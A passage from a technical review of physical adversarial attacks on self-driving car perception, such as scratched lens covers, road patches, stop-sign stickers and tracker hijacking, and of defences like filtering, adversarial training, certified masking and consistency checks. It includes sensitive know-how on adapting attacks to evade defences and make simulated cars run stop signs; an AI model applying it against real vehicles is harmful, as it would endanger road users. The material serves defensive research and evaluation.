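| DCPI-Depth | Night | +6.2% | −8.8% | +35.9% |

The computed scratches had a larger effect than the random ones in every row, though sometimes only slightly. The comparison probably overstates their advantage, because the column for random scratches averages positive and negative shifts. If one random scratch makes a car seem 15% closer and another makes it seem 15% farther away, the average is zero, although either could mislead the software. The table is good evidence that computing a scratch lets the attacker choose the direction of the error, but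 weaker evidence about how harmful a single random scratch can be.

In detectors that estimate an object's position in three dimensions, computed scratches changed the estimated distance by at most 8.5%, and random scratches changed it by no more than 1.3% on average. The effect also depends on the scene. When He and colleagues tested scratches on new roads and vehicles at similar distances and angles, the distance models' estimates shifted by 24% to 92% as much as they had in the original scenes.

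For the physical test, the researchers filmed an approaching white SUV with two cameras mounted one above the other, one with a clean cover and one with a scratched cover. In the strongest case, the SUV seemed to be about 26 metres away when it was about 20 metres away. A car travelling at 72 km/h covers those six metres in 0.3 seconds. The cameras were stationary and no software was controlling a car's brakes, so the test measured the error in distance but not its consequences.

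Two controls make this result more convincing. At night, with the SUV's lights off, the same scratched cover changed the average estimate by less than 2%. In daylight, the researchers tried one scratch pattern computed to lower a 3D detector's estimate of the SUV's distance and another computed to raise it, and each shifted the estimate in the intended direction, which damage to the cover alone would not explain.

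A second camera did not solve the problem either. When He and colleagues scratched one side of a commercial stereo camera, it measured a surface 21 metres away as about 2 metres away in the area of the streak.

### What a soiling detector might notice

Neither Li and colleagues nor He and colleagues report running a soiling detector on their altered images, so how well one would work has to be inferred from what these detectors are designed to detect.

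Li and colleagues' dots should be the easiest to notice. In their example, each dot has a radius of 40 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide, so six dots that don't overlap cover up to 60% of the picture. The dots are faint and soft-edged, much like thin dirt, and Valeo's tile network labelled only 1% of tiles with transparent soiling as clean. But that network was trained on ordinary dirt, and coloured dots may look different enough that it misses them. An attacker who knows the detector could also choose dots that it classifies as clean.

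Scratches are harder to detect because they barely show in the image without a bright light. When a streak does appear, a soiling detector may react to it, since Valeo's network often mistook sun glare for opaque dirt. But engineers want to remove that kind of false alarm, and a detector trained to ignore glare might ignore the streak as well.

A film that turns the camera's view leaves the picture clear, so software that looks for blur and blockage has little to detect. Calipari and colleagues propose looking for physical traces of the film and checking whether the scene makes sense.

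A car may correctly detect a problem with its lens and still respond in the wrong way. Many cars would first wash the lens, which doesn't repair a scratch and may not remove a sticker. If the car still detects a problem in the same part of the image after several washes, that would be a good reason to have someone inspect the camera.

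## Defences within the vision model

A soiling detector can at best report that a camera needs attention. Other defences try to get the right output from an image that an attacker has already altered. Most are one of four types.

| Family | What goes in | What the software does | What comes out | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Each camera image | Blurs, rounds or rebuilds the pixels | A cleaned image for the unchanged model | It also destroys detail that the car needs |
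| Adversarial training | Training images with attacks added | Adjusts the model's weights | A new model, used like the old one | It meets an attack unlike those in training |
| Finding and removing patches | Each camera image | Marks suspicious areas and covers them | An image without those areas | It misses a patch or removes a real object |
| Certified defence | Each camera image and an assumed patch size | Runs the model on many partly covered copies | An output that, for some images, no such patch can change | The patch is larger than assumed, or the car has no time to wait |

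*IPG* (2025), which describes a way of generating patches for training, still calls comprehensive protection against them "an elusive goal".

### Attackers who know the defence

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and designs the pattern to get past it. Suppose the car cleans each image with a step *D* before the model *f* processes it. The attacker adds *D* to the earlier objective and optimises the pattern through both:

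minimise over *p*: E [ *J*( *f*( *D*( *A*(*x*, *p*, *t*) ) ), *y* ) ]

If *D* has no usable gradient, for instance because it rounds values, the attacker can compute the gradient of a smooth approximation instead. If *D* searches for a telltale feature, the attacker can add a penalty for that feature. One defence, LGS, smooths areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* reports that an attacker can bypass it fairly easily by making the patch smoother.

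The same benchmark includes Zmask, which looks for unusually strong activity inside the network, and Jedi, which looks for areas dense with unpredictable detail. These features are harder for an attacker to avoid, because a patch without them tends to lose much of its effect.

Tests with ready-made patches measure protection only against attackers who don't know about the defence. Attackers may well know about it, because anyone can buy the car and take it apart.

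### Filters that remove the attack and the distance

The simple filters that failed against road patches did little better on two other driving tasks. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested them on stop-sign detection, using the public detector YOLOv8, and on estimating the distance to the car ahead, using openpilot's own network. They altered recorded images digitally and report no adaptive attack.

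Of the attacks on stop signs, RP2 was the closest to a real sticker. With RP2 patterns on the signs, the detector's mean average precision was 89.0. The median filter, which was also tried on road patches, raised that to only 89.5. Against random noise, the same filter raised the score from 70.5 to 94.6. A median filter removes isolated odd pixels well, but a sticker's blotches are many pixels wide.

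In the distance test, the most effective filter for nearby cars was randomisation, which resizes and pads the image at random or adds noise. The table gives the average error in metres, relative to the network's estimate for the unaltered image. A negative error means that the network underestimated the distance to the car ahead.

| Change to the image | Under 20 m, no filter | Under 20 m, randomised | 60–80 m, no filter | 60–80 m, randomised |
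|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.3 | 4.5 | 0.1 | −24.2 |
| One gradient step (FGSM) | 18.3 | 4.6 | 4.7 | −22.0 |
| Many gradient steps (Auto-PGD) | 34.5 | 5.0 | 8.5 | −21.3 |
| Patch updated every frame (CAP-Attack) | 29.6 | 4.7 | 6.8 | −21.4 |

With randomisation, the errors hardly depend on the attack. The network estimates that nearby cars are almost 5 metres too far away and distant cars more than 20 metres too close, even with random noise, which barely affected it without randomisation. The filter removes most of the attack's influence, but also much of the information about distance. Chen, Wang and colleagues give no filtered results for unaltered images, so the row for random noise is the best available indication of how much accuracy the filter would lose in normal driving.

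Filtering took about 20 milliseconds per image. A diffusion model that rebuilds the whole picture raised the stop-sign score under RP2 to 93.7 and cut the largest error for nearby cars from 34.5 to 5.0 metres, but it took one to two seconds per image. At 72 km/h, a car travels 20 to 40 metres in that time.

### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training changes the model instead of the image. At each step, the software computes an attack on the current model, then adjusts the weights so that the model gets the attacked image right:

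minimise over θ: E [ max over δ: *L*( *f*_θ(*x* + δ), *y* ) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, δ is the attacker's change, *y* is the correct output and *L* is the loss. Training needs a new attack after each adjustment to the weights, because the previous attack no longer suits them.

*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adapted this method to object detectors. It places a patch at random within the box around an object, divides the patch into 64 squares and keeps the half to which the detector is most sensitive. It also alters the whole image by at most 4 brightness steps out of 255. About half of the objects get no patch, so that the detector also learns from clean ones.

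The researchers tested the retrained detector on photographs of people, using attacks computed against that detector, which is the adaptive attack for this kind of defence. The scores are average precision, out of 100.

| Training of the detector | No attack | Patch on the person |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2 | 37.3 |
| With square patches only | not given | 35.4 |
| With patches and faint changes | not given | 72.8 |
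| Full method | 95.4 | 77.6 |

Training on patches alone did not help, and most of the gain came from adding barely visible changes. The full method also raised the score against clothing covered in an adversarial pattern from almost zero to between 56 and 60. Larger training patches made the detector worse in some tests, possibly because they hide too much of the object for the detector to learn from.

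The benefit of adversarial training depends on the detector. It raised the score against the patch only from 53.9 to 58.0 for a detector called FCOS, but from 2.4 to 56.3 for another, DN-DETR. These tests covered people rather than traffic scenes. Adversarial training adds no processing step in the car, since it changes only the model's weights.

Results on driving data are more uneven. When Chen, Wang and colleagues trained YOLOv8 on stop signs with RP2 patterns, the detector became more vulnerable to a different kind of attack. Its score under the one-step attack fell from 72.7 to 40.8.

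Training on a mixture of four attacks gave a better balance, cutting the largest error for nearby cars from 34.5 to 5.8 metres. However, the same network placed distant cars 43 metres too close when the images contained random noise. Chen, Wang and colleagues suggest that the training favoured nearby objects at the expense of distant ones. That does not fully explain the result, because the error at the same distance was at most 1.5 metres under the other three attacks.

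They also tried contrastive learning, which trains a network to produce similar internal features for different versions of the same picture. The stop-sign score was above 99 without an attack and between 90 and 93 with RP2, slightly above the original detector's 89.0. Like adversarial training, contrastive learning adds no processing time while driving. They do not report testing either kind of retrained model against an adaptive attack.

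### Finding and removing patches

A patch remover searches each image for areas that look like an attack, paints over any it finds, often in black, and passes the result to the ordinary detector. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* compared nine such defences and two certified ones, using 94 kinds of patches on photographs of people. Eleven detectors had an average score of 30.7 without a defence.

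| Defence | How it finds patches | Score with ready-made patches | Time per image | Against adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | Network trained on examples of patches | 60.9 | 44 ms | Easily bypassed |
| NutNet | Generative model that reacts to areas unlike clean images | 76.5 | 71 ms | More vulnerable than PAD |
| PAD | Large segmentation model that looks for areas that don't fit the scene | 76.1 | about 30 s | Relatively robust |

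A camera that takes 20 frames a second leaves 50 milliseconds to process each one. SAC runs within that time on the researchers' computer, but it is the easiest of the three defences to bypass. PAD resists adaptive attacks but takes half a minute. According to the benchmark, this resistance comes partly from the difficulty of computing gradients through such a complex model, so an attacker with a better approximation of those gradients might do more damage.

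Li, Zhu and colleagues tested several patch removers against adaptive patches and also measured their effect on clean images. SAC left the clean score at 96.2 and scored 57.1 under attack. Jedi scored 92.3 on clean images and 64.4 under attack, while NAPGuard scored 96.1 and 47.0. Under attack, all three did better than the undefended detector, which scored 37.3, but worse than adversarial training, which scored 77.6.

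NAPGuard helped much less against the adaptive patches than against ready-made ones. It raised a detector's score from 46.4 to 85.8 against ready-made patches in the benchmark, but added less than 10 points for the same type of detector against the adaptive patches. The two tests used different images and patches, so knowledge of the defence may not explain the whole difference.

Removers also have trouble with patches unlike those they were trained on. Against one pattern, the score was 4.2 even with SAC. Retraining SAC on the researchers' larger collection, which did not include that pattern, raised the score to 71.3. But the same retraining of another remover, Ad-YOLO, raised its score against that pattern only from 18.3 to 22.4.

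A defence that removes patches can do harm even when nobody is attacking. On 540 photographs of printed patches, PAD performed worse than many of the other defences because it often mistook people for patches. On a road, that error would erase a pedestrian from the image before the detector processed it.

### Two masks and a proof

A certified defence comes with a proof that covers every possible pattern up to a stated size. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) relies on the fact that a covered patch has no effect. The patch's location is unknown, so the software tries masks in different positions across the whole image.

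Let the image be *n* pixels wide, the largest expected patch *p* pixels wide, and the number of mask positions along each side *k*. The distance between neighbouring positions, *s*, and the width of the mask, *m*, are

*s* = (*n* − *p* + 1) / *k*, rounded up

*m* = *p* + *s* − 1

For a 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel patch and six positions, *s* is 193/6 rounded up, or 33, and *m* is 64. The masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160. The last step is shorter because the mask must end at the edge of the image. Six positions in each direction make 36 masks.

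Any 32-pixel patch fits entirely under at least one of these masks. The first covers pixels 0 to 63 and the second covers pixels 33 to 96. A patch that starts at pixel 32 or earlier fits under the first, and one that starts at pixel 33 fits under the second. *PatchCURE* (2023) uses the same rule to set the mask width.

For each incoming image, the software does the following:

1. It classifies 36 copies of the image, each with one mask. If all the labels agree, it outputs that label.
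2. If they don't, it takes each mask that gave a minority label and adds each of the 36 masks on top. If all 36 results agree, it outputs the minority label.
3. If no minority label passes this test, it outputs the majority label.

Suppose a stop sign carries a patch that makes the classifier output "speed limit". With 35 of the 36 masks, enough of the patch remains visible to produce that label. The remaining mask covers the patch, and the classifier outputs "stop". Adding a second mask anywhere else still leaves a recognisable stop sign, so all 36 second-round results are "stop". The software therefore outputs "stop", the minority label from the first round.

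To certify a photograph, the researchers check whether the classifier labels the clean version correctly under every pair of masks. There are 666 combinations, made up of 630 pairs of different masks (36 × 35 / 2) and 36 cases in which both masks are in the same place. If the classifier is right in all of them, no patch of up to 32 by 32 pixels can make the defence mislabel that photograph.

The proof rests on the mask that covers the patch. Under that mask, the attacked image is identical to the clean image with the same mask. The defence could go wrong in three ways, and each is impossible:

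- All 36 masks give the same wrong label in step 1. This can't happen because the covering mask gives the right one.
- A wrong minority label passes step 2. This can't happen because one of the second masks covers the patch and brings back the right label, which breaks the agreement.
- A wrong majority label wins in step 3. This can't happen because the right label would then be in the minority, and the covering mask would already have carried it through step 2.

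The proof does not depend on the attacker's pattern, so knowing the defence does not help the attacker. Xiang and colleagues therefore did not need to test adaptive attacks. However, the proof requires the 666 answers to be correct, not only to agree. Checking this takes the sign's true label, which a moving car does not have, so the certificate applies to test photographs and not to live camera frames. If all 36 labels agree while the car is driving, the patch did not determine the answer, but the classifier may still be wrong.

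### The price in time

Xiang and colleagues tested the defence on everyday photographs from 1,000 classes, against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels. Their best classifier was right on 84.8% of clean photographs without the defence and 83.9% with it. For 62.1% of the photographs, they could certify that the defended classifier would be right wherever the patch was placed and whatever it showed.

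A version with nearly the same accuracy took 672 milliseconds per photograph. In that time, a car at 72 km/h travels 13 metres and a camera running at 20 frames a second takes 13 more frames. Using fewer, larger masks cut the time to 79 milliseconds, which is still too slow for that frame rate on the same hardware, and lowered the certified share to 44.3%. The running time also varies, because disagreement in the first round triggers more checks, so an attacker could slow the defence down without changing its output.

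The masked copies do not depend on each other, so several processors could share the work. Xiang and colleagues also suggest checking only some of the frames. Newer research addresses both the amount of computation and the missing label. *CertMask* (2025) looks for a theoretically optimal arrangement of masks, and *MRCert* (2026) aims to certify images that already contain a patch.

### Patches that no mask can cover

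A certificate holds only for the shapes and numbers of patches that the masks can cover. Xiang and colleagues measured the effect of giving the attacker more freedom, using 500 photographs and new sets of masks for each case.

| What the attacker may add | Photographs certified |
|---|---|
| One square covering 1% of the image | 68.2% |
| One rectangle of any shape covering 1% | 49.8% |
| One square covering 2% | 63.2% |
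| Two squares covering 1% each | 45.8% |

In a separate test with larger square patches, the certified share was 46.1% for a patch of 64 by 64 pixels and 20.5% for one of 112 by 112 pixels, which covers a quarter of the image.

The Dirty Road Patch was up to 36 metres long and wider than the lane, so a mask that hid it would also hide the lane lines. The proof requires correct answers under the masks, but no lane detector could reliably find the lane with its lines hidden, even on a clean road.

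The number of mask combinations grows quickly with the number of stickers. To handle two patches with the same 36 masks, the software has to start with 666 combinations, as many as the whole certificate required for one patch. The certificate for two patches has to cover up to four masks at once, which makes more than 66,000 combinations.

Disturbances on the lens leave even less of the picture intact, so masks that removed them would remove the road too. The six translucent dots that Li, Schmidt and Kolter put on a camera could cover up to 60% of the picture, and a film that turns the camera's view changes all of it.

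### From one label to a list of objects

Double masking relies on a classifier giving one answer per image, which should not change when a mask covers part of a stop sign. An object detector lists the objects it finds, and it should drop a distant pedestrian from that list when a mask covers them. For a detector, disagreement between masked copies therefore no longer indicates an attack.

*PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends double masking to classifiers that name several things in one picture but don't locate them, as detectors do. A natural rule for detectors is to keep every object that appears in at least one masked copy. A patch then can't hide a pedestrian as long as one copy covers the patch and leaves the pedestrian visible. But the rule also keeps a nonexistent car that a patch causes the detector to report, since most copies leave that patch in view.

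ObjectSeeker, a certified detector, exhaustively works through the possible positions of the patch, and the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of patches. In the benchmark of patch defences, one patch lowered the YOLOv3 detector's score to 32.2. ObjectSeeker raised it to 69.2 and DetectorGuard, another certified defence, to 68.5. NutNet, which is not certified, reached 87.4.

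That comparison favours NutNet because the attacker ignored all the defences. Neither kind of number is a guarantee. ObjectSeeker's 69.2 is its score against one attack, and its certified minimum may be lower. Li, Zhu and colleagues judge that certified methods so far work only for very small changes and take too long.

### A detector that needs 0.16 milliseconds

Detecting an attack is easier and much faster than restoring the correct output. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to recognise three attacks on a car's cameras: blur caused by sound, coloured stripes caused by electromagnetic interference, and digitally inserted ghost objects. The network compares three overlapping camera views over two successive frames, a simple form of consistency check, and takes 0.16 milliseconds on a graphics card.

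In the CARLA simulator, blurring every frame lowered one end-to-end system's driving score from 100 to 0.13, and blurring every eleventh frame lowered it to 36. The score combines the distance completed with penalties for collisions and traffic offences. Each system drove only one route, and some stronger attacks did less harm than weaker ones, so the individual scores are uncertain.

The detector classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, including 1,780 without an attack. If the samples were independent, no errors in 1,780 would still be consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 0.17%, which could mean 120 false alarms an hour at 20 frames a second.

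The test also used the same three attacks as the training, none of which was a sticker or printed patch. Two other methods the researchers tried, which learn only what normal images look like, detected the blur but did no better than chance on the ghost objects. There is little reason to expect the trained detector to detect a kind of attack absent from its training.

Sahu and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know about the detector. They argue that an adaptive attack would need very precise sound or radio signals. This argument is plausible for two of the three attacks but does not apply to the digital one. They leave the car's response to an alarm, such as a safe stop, to future work.

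### Braking harder for a late detection

Another option is to accept that the model will sometimes detect a sign late. *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (Romano Martinez, Carter and colleagues, 2025) used stop signs in the CARLA simulator, altered with patterns modelled on published attacks. In the main test, a car approached at 85 km/h and braked with constant force once it detected the sign with enough confidence.

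The first countermeasure adjusts how hard the vehicle brakes. The software estimates the distance *d* to the sign from the height of its bounding box in the image, then calculates the deceleration needed to stop within that distance from speed *v*, which is *v*² / (2*d*). At 85 km/h, stopping for a sign detected at 39 metres requires about 7.1 metres per second squared, and for one detected at 35 metres about 8.0. The second countermeasure is a side camera that triggers full braking when it detects the sign.

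| Test | Where the car stopped |
|---|---|
| Normal sign | 4.3 m before the sign |
| Altered sign | 10.3 m past it |
| Altered sign, adjusted braking | 7.0 m before it |
| Altered sign, side camera | 3.0 m before it |

Both countermeasures worked here because the attack only delayed detection. Adjusted braking does not help if the car never detects the sign, and even a late detection can leave too little room to stop. In one of the later tests with both countermeasures, the car began to brake 25.6 metres from an altered sign and took 2.55 seconds to stop. If it was again travelling at 85 km/h, it needed about 30 metres and would have stopped past the sign. Romano Martinez and colleagues report a complete stop but give no final position for that test.

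The researchers did not test the defence against an adaptive attack. An attacker who knew about the side camera could also optimise the pattern for that camera's viewing angle, or put a second pattern where only that camera would record it.

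## Checks across time, maps and other sensors

A side camera can make up for a late detection by giving the car a second view of the same sign. Most cars can also compare a camera frame with earlier frames, a stored map, or radar and lidar data. An error in one frame leads to a wrong manoeuvre only if none of the comparisons the car makes corrects it.

Even then, the error may not affect how the car drives. According to Zhang and colleagues' review of sensor attacks, it usually has to last for many frames, involve something close to the car's path, and occur when it would change the car's plan. For example, hiding a speed-limit sign has no effect on a car in a slow queue.

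### How a tracker bridges missed detections

Tracking software stores a record, or track, of each object, with its position and speed. For every new frame, a typical tracker does the following:

1. It predicts where each object should be by now, usually with a Kalman filter, a standard method of combining predictions with noisy measurements.
2. It matches the predicted boxes to the newly detected ones, mostly by how much they overlap.
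3. It corrects the matched tracks. If the filter predicts a car at 20 metres, the detector places it at 21 metres and the detection has a weight of 0.4, the new estimate is 20.4 metres.
4. It keeps each unmatched track for a while at its predicted position.

The tracker creates a track after *H* consecutive detections and deletes it after *R* consecutive misses. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) cites a recommendation of 0.2 seconds for *H* and two seconds for *R*, which is 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames a second. The estimate that a hiding attack must succeed in at least 98% of 60 frames assumes this setting. Baidu's Apollo uses 4 frames for *H* and 6 for *R*, so an attacker needs only a tenth as many consecutive misses to delete a track.

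The table shows how much this matters if every frame has the same, independent chance of a miss.

| Chance of a miss per frame | Six particular frames all missed | Six misses in a row somewhere in 20 frames | 60 particular frames all missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% | 12% | practically 0% |
| 90% | 53% | 97% | 0.2% |
| 98% | 89% | over 99% | 30% |

Real frames are not independent, because the distance, angle and light barely change from one to the next. A pattern that causes a miss in one frame will probably cause another in the next, so misses come in clusters.

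Clusters of missed detections make it easier to delete a track, but where they occur matters more than how long they last. If an attack hides a stop sign in every frame beyond 20 metres and in none closer, it will delete the track. But under Apollo's settings, four detections in a row restore the sign, and the car will stop if it still has enough distance.

### Stop-sign attacks in a complete driving system

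In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) measured how often attacks that hide stop signs make a car fail to stop. They used RP2, SIB and FTE, the three attacks that a later study tried on production cars on a parking roof. They filmed full-sized printed signs from 45 to 4 metres away and recorded how often four public detectors found each sign in nine distance bands.

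They then reproduced these detection rates in a driving simulator. A tracker, Apollo's planner and openpilot's speed controller drove the simulated car towards a stop sign at 25, 30 and 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h), ten times at each speed. The attacks had hidden the sign in 5% to 71% of filmed frames, depending on the attack and detector, but the car never ran the sign.

At 30 mph, the car needed about 15 metres to stop. Between 15 and 20 metres from the sign, the YOLOv3 detector still found the SIB version in 90.4% of frames, so the tracker had stored the sign before the car had to brake.

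The highest frame-level rate, 71.2% for RP2 on the older YOLOv2 detector, also says little about the pattern. The published detection rates show why.

| Distance from the sign | Unaltered sign detected | RP2 sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% |
| 25–45 m | 0% | 0% |

The 71.2% is an average across all nine distance bands. In the five bands beyond 20 metres, the detector never found either the altered or the unaltered sign. Between 10 and 20 metres, it found the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

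Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned two of the attacks to suit a moving car. A sign's width in the image is inversely proportional to its distance, so it stays small for most of the approach. At constant speed, the number of frames at each width *s* is proportional to 1/*s*². A sign therefore takes about four times as many frames to grow from 50 to 51 pixels as from 100 to 101. Earlier attacks weighted every size equally, which overemphasized close views. The redesigned attacks used the 1/*s*² weighting and left out distances at which the car could no longer stop in time.

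| Attack and detector | Speed | Runs past the sign, original | Runs past the sign, redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The 10% result also needed a smoothness penalty. A slower car is harder to fool because it can stop in a shorter distance. The pattern therefore has to keep working until the car is closer to the sign, where the pattern is weakest.

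These results make it hard to treat the tracker as a defence by itself. The original attacks failed largely because their designers had optimised them for the wrong distances, and correcting that restored much of their effectiveness. The 0% results also depend on hard braking. With gentler braking of 3.4 metres per second squared, the original FTE attack on YOLOv5 made the car run the sign at 35 mph in 20% of trials with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with those of Autoware, another open-source system.

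Some older attacks worked even without a redesign. The original version of a T-shirt with a pattern that hides its wearer led to collisions with the simulated pedestrian in an average of 47% of runs, compared with 82% for the redesigned version.

However, the redesigned attacks assume full knowledge of the detector, and Wang, Luo and colleagues did not test them on a production car. The simulator also drew missed detections at random within each distance band, so if real misses cluster, it underestimates how often an attack deletes a track.

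Few studies test whether an attack makes the whole vehicle fail. In *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024) started from 9,748 search results and selected 21 papers that did. They point out that the safety standards ANSI/UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 already stress the link between a model's errors and the vehicle's failures.

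### Attacks on the tracker itself

An attacker can also exploit the tracker's predictions. Jia and colleagues introduced tracker hijacking, the idea behind the later attack that used a screen to make a car seem to slide sideways.

A test on 20 recorded clips used digitally altered images. When three frames in a row were attacked, hijacking succeeded in nearly all cases, while an attack that only hid the object succeeded in at most 25%.

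Because of the two thresholds, hijacking can leave a false track for longer than it hides a real car. Under the recommended settings, a car that seems to move out of the way is missing from the tracker's output for about 0.2 seconds, in which an autonomous vehicle at 72 km/h travels 4 metres. A parked car that seems to pull out can leave a false track for two seconds, or 40 metres at the same speed. Causing a needless stop may therefore be easier than causing a crash into the car ahead.

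Zhang and colleagues found an attack that requires less precision. Apollo and Autoware are less likely to match a detection to an existing track if the object types differ. In a test on recorded driving data, the researchers directly changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second, without using a patch. The tracker, a public research model, dropped the car's track and started a new one, which was too short for the next module to predict the car's path.

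An attacker may be able to confuse a tracker by movement alone, without a pattern, as Wang, Man and colleagues (2025) did in *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory*. Many Kalman filters predict an object's position as if its speed and direction stay the same from one frame to the next. If a person suddenly speeds up or slows down beside someone else, the predicted box can land on the other person, and the tracker then assigns the first person's track to them. The software might then predict that a pedestrian walking along the road is about to cross it.

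In simulation, the attack always worked against the tracker it was computed for and up to 93% of the time against five others. Simple manoeuvres by people in the real world worked up to 45% of the time. Filters and patch removers cannot stop this attack, because every image is genuine.

Newer trackers combine evidence from several frames inside one network. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) acknowledges that this reduces the effect of disturbances in single frames, but presents attacks on the information the network passes from one frame to the next.

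### Comparing detections with motion and maps

A tracker smooths over an odd frame without reporting it, while a consistency check flags it as a possible error. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes one monitor that looks for objects that keep appearing and disappearing, and another that learns how large a bounding box should be at each place in the image.

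Checking a tracked car's sideways speed is a stricter test. To move from one lane to the next between two frames, the car would have to cover 3.6 metres in 0.05 seconds, a speed of 259 km/h. Even the 0.6-metre jump that a typical tracker accepts implies 43 km/h. A limit on sideways speed would flag both, but ordinary errors in the box's position can also look like fast movement, so a tight limit causes false alarms.

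A check can also compare an object's motion with its class. A real car has height, so its roof stays near the horizon in the image as the camera approaches. A flat poster on the asphalt moves down the image with the road around it. If the camera is 1.4 metres above the road and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a point on the poster is 100 pixels below the horizon at 14 metres and 200 pixels at 7 metres. The roof of a car 1.4 metres tall is level with the horizon at both distances.

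*Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) describes a method that uses motion to find false cars in lidar data. The paper reports that the method had a detection success rate of 98% and ran 41 times a second. These attacks used false laser signals, so the results do not show how well the method would work on printed patterns.

*Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (2024) uses a language model to detect such inconsistencies. In its case studies, the driving agent detected that a stop sign had turned into a speed-limit sign and that the car ahead had jumped to the left lane. In the second case, the agent changed to the right lane. This avoided the car ahead, but changing lanes in response to a false alarm carries its own risk.

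Checks over time work best against attacks whose effect varies from frame to frame. A pattern that produces the same error in every frame passes them. By contrast, *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) found that the estimated probability of a stop sign rose and fell over the whole detection range in one simulated approach to an altered sign in severe glare. Such instability is easy to notice, but it does not show whether a sticker or the sun caused it.

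Another approach compares two models' results for the same frame. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) checks boxes from an object detector against outlines from a segmentation model, which marks the pixels belonging to each object. An attacker then has to fool both models in matching ways. But both models process the same pixels, so an attacker who knows about the check can optimise the attack against both.

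A map gives the car information that does not come from the current image. If the map records a stop sign at a junction, the car can stop there even when a sticker hides the sign from the camera. Zhang and colleagues note that attacks on sign recognition generally depend on the car having no map data. A car that stores the signs it has detected builds a short-lived map, but it can store false signs too.

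Maps go out of date and may omit temporary signs at roadworks, which a car must still obey. A cautious rule is to stop if either the map or the camera indicates a stop sign. This protects against missing a hidden sign, but not against stopping for one that the camera detects falsely. Ignoring every sign that is missing from the map would protect against false detections but not against hidden signs.

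A map can also show when a detected lane has the wrong shape. In Sato and colleagues' small-scale test, a printed patch led openpilot to request about 24° of steering. For the car in the earlier drift calculation, that angle would produce a curve with a radius of about 97 metres, which clearly conflicts with a map showing a straight highway.

An attacker who knows about the check could aim for a gentler bend. At 72 km/h, a radius of about 1,700 metres is enough to move the car 0.735 metres sideways in 2.5 seconds. Twenty metres ahead, that bend differs from a straight line by only 12 centimetres, so the check would catch it only if both the map and the car's estimate of its own position were very accurate.

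### When the lane lines become uncertain

Lane detection software can also use its own uncertainty as a warning. In *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*, Jiao, Liang and colleagues (2021) found that openpilot's confidence in the lane lines dropped sharply as the car approached a Dirty Road Patch but stayed fairly stable on roads without one.

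Because confidence alone does not show how far the detected lines might be from the real ones, the researchers combined two estimates of uncertainty for each point on a lane line. For the first, they trained the network to predict how noisy each position is. For the second, they ran the network 20 times, each time switching off a random fifth of the units in some layers, and measured how much the results varied. The total uncertainty is the sum of the two variances.

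When confidence falls below a threshold, the software makes four changes:

- It uses the most confident lane detection from the last seven frames, or 0.35 seconds.
- It widens the possible position of each lane line by the estimated uncertainty and gives the less certain line less weight.
- It mixes the resulting path with openpilot's original one.
- It brakes to reduce speed.

With *c* as the confidence, the mixed path is

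(1 − *c*) × cautious path + *c* × original path

Suppose that at some point the original path is 0.5 metres too far left, the cautious path is 0.1 metres too far left, and *c* is 0.2. The mixed path is then 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18 metres too far left.

In a closed-loop simulator, the researchers varied the patch's position and the share of its pixels that the attacker could change. With the original software, the car drifted 0.8 to 1.2 metres sideways, enough to leave a highway lane. With the defence, it drifted 0.1 to 0.4 metres, a reduction of 55% to 91%. On recorded highway images, where the defence could not change the car's speed, it reduced a drift of more than 1.5 metres by about 67%.

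These percentages measure sideways drift, not crashes or the share of attacks stopped. The results are still strong because the car stayed in its lane in all the simulator settings and the software ran at about 20 frames a second. But the attack was not adaptive. An attacker who knows the defence could add a term to the loss that keeps openpilot's confidence high, so the defence never switches on. Jiao and colleagues also give no false-alarm rate for worn paint, shadows or ordinary stains, any of which might make the car brake for no reason.

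### Camera against lidar and radar

Lidar and radar can contradict a camera when an attack changes an object's appearance but not its shape.

| Attack on the camera | What lidar measures | Does it contradict the camera? |
|---|---|---|
| A patch hides a car | A solid object | Yes |
| A poster on the road looks like a car to the detector | A flat road | Yes |
| Stickers hide or change a stop sign | A plate on a pole | Not about what the sign means |
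| A road patch bends the detected lane | A flat road | No |
| An object's shape misleads both sensors | An object that the software misses or misclassifies | Not reliably |

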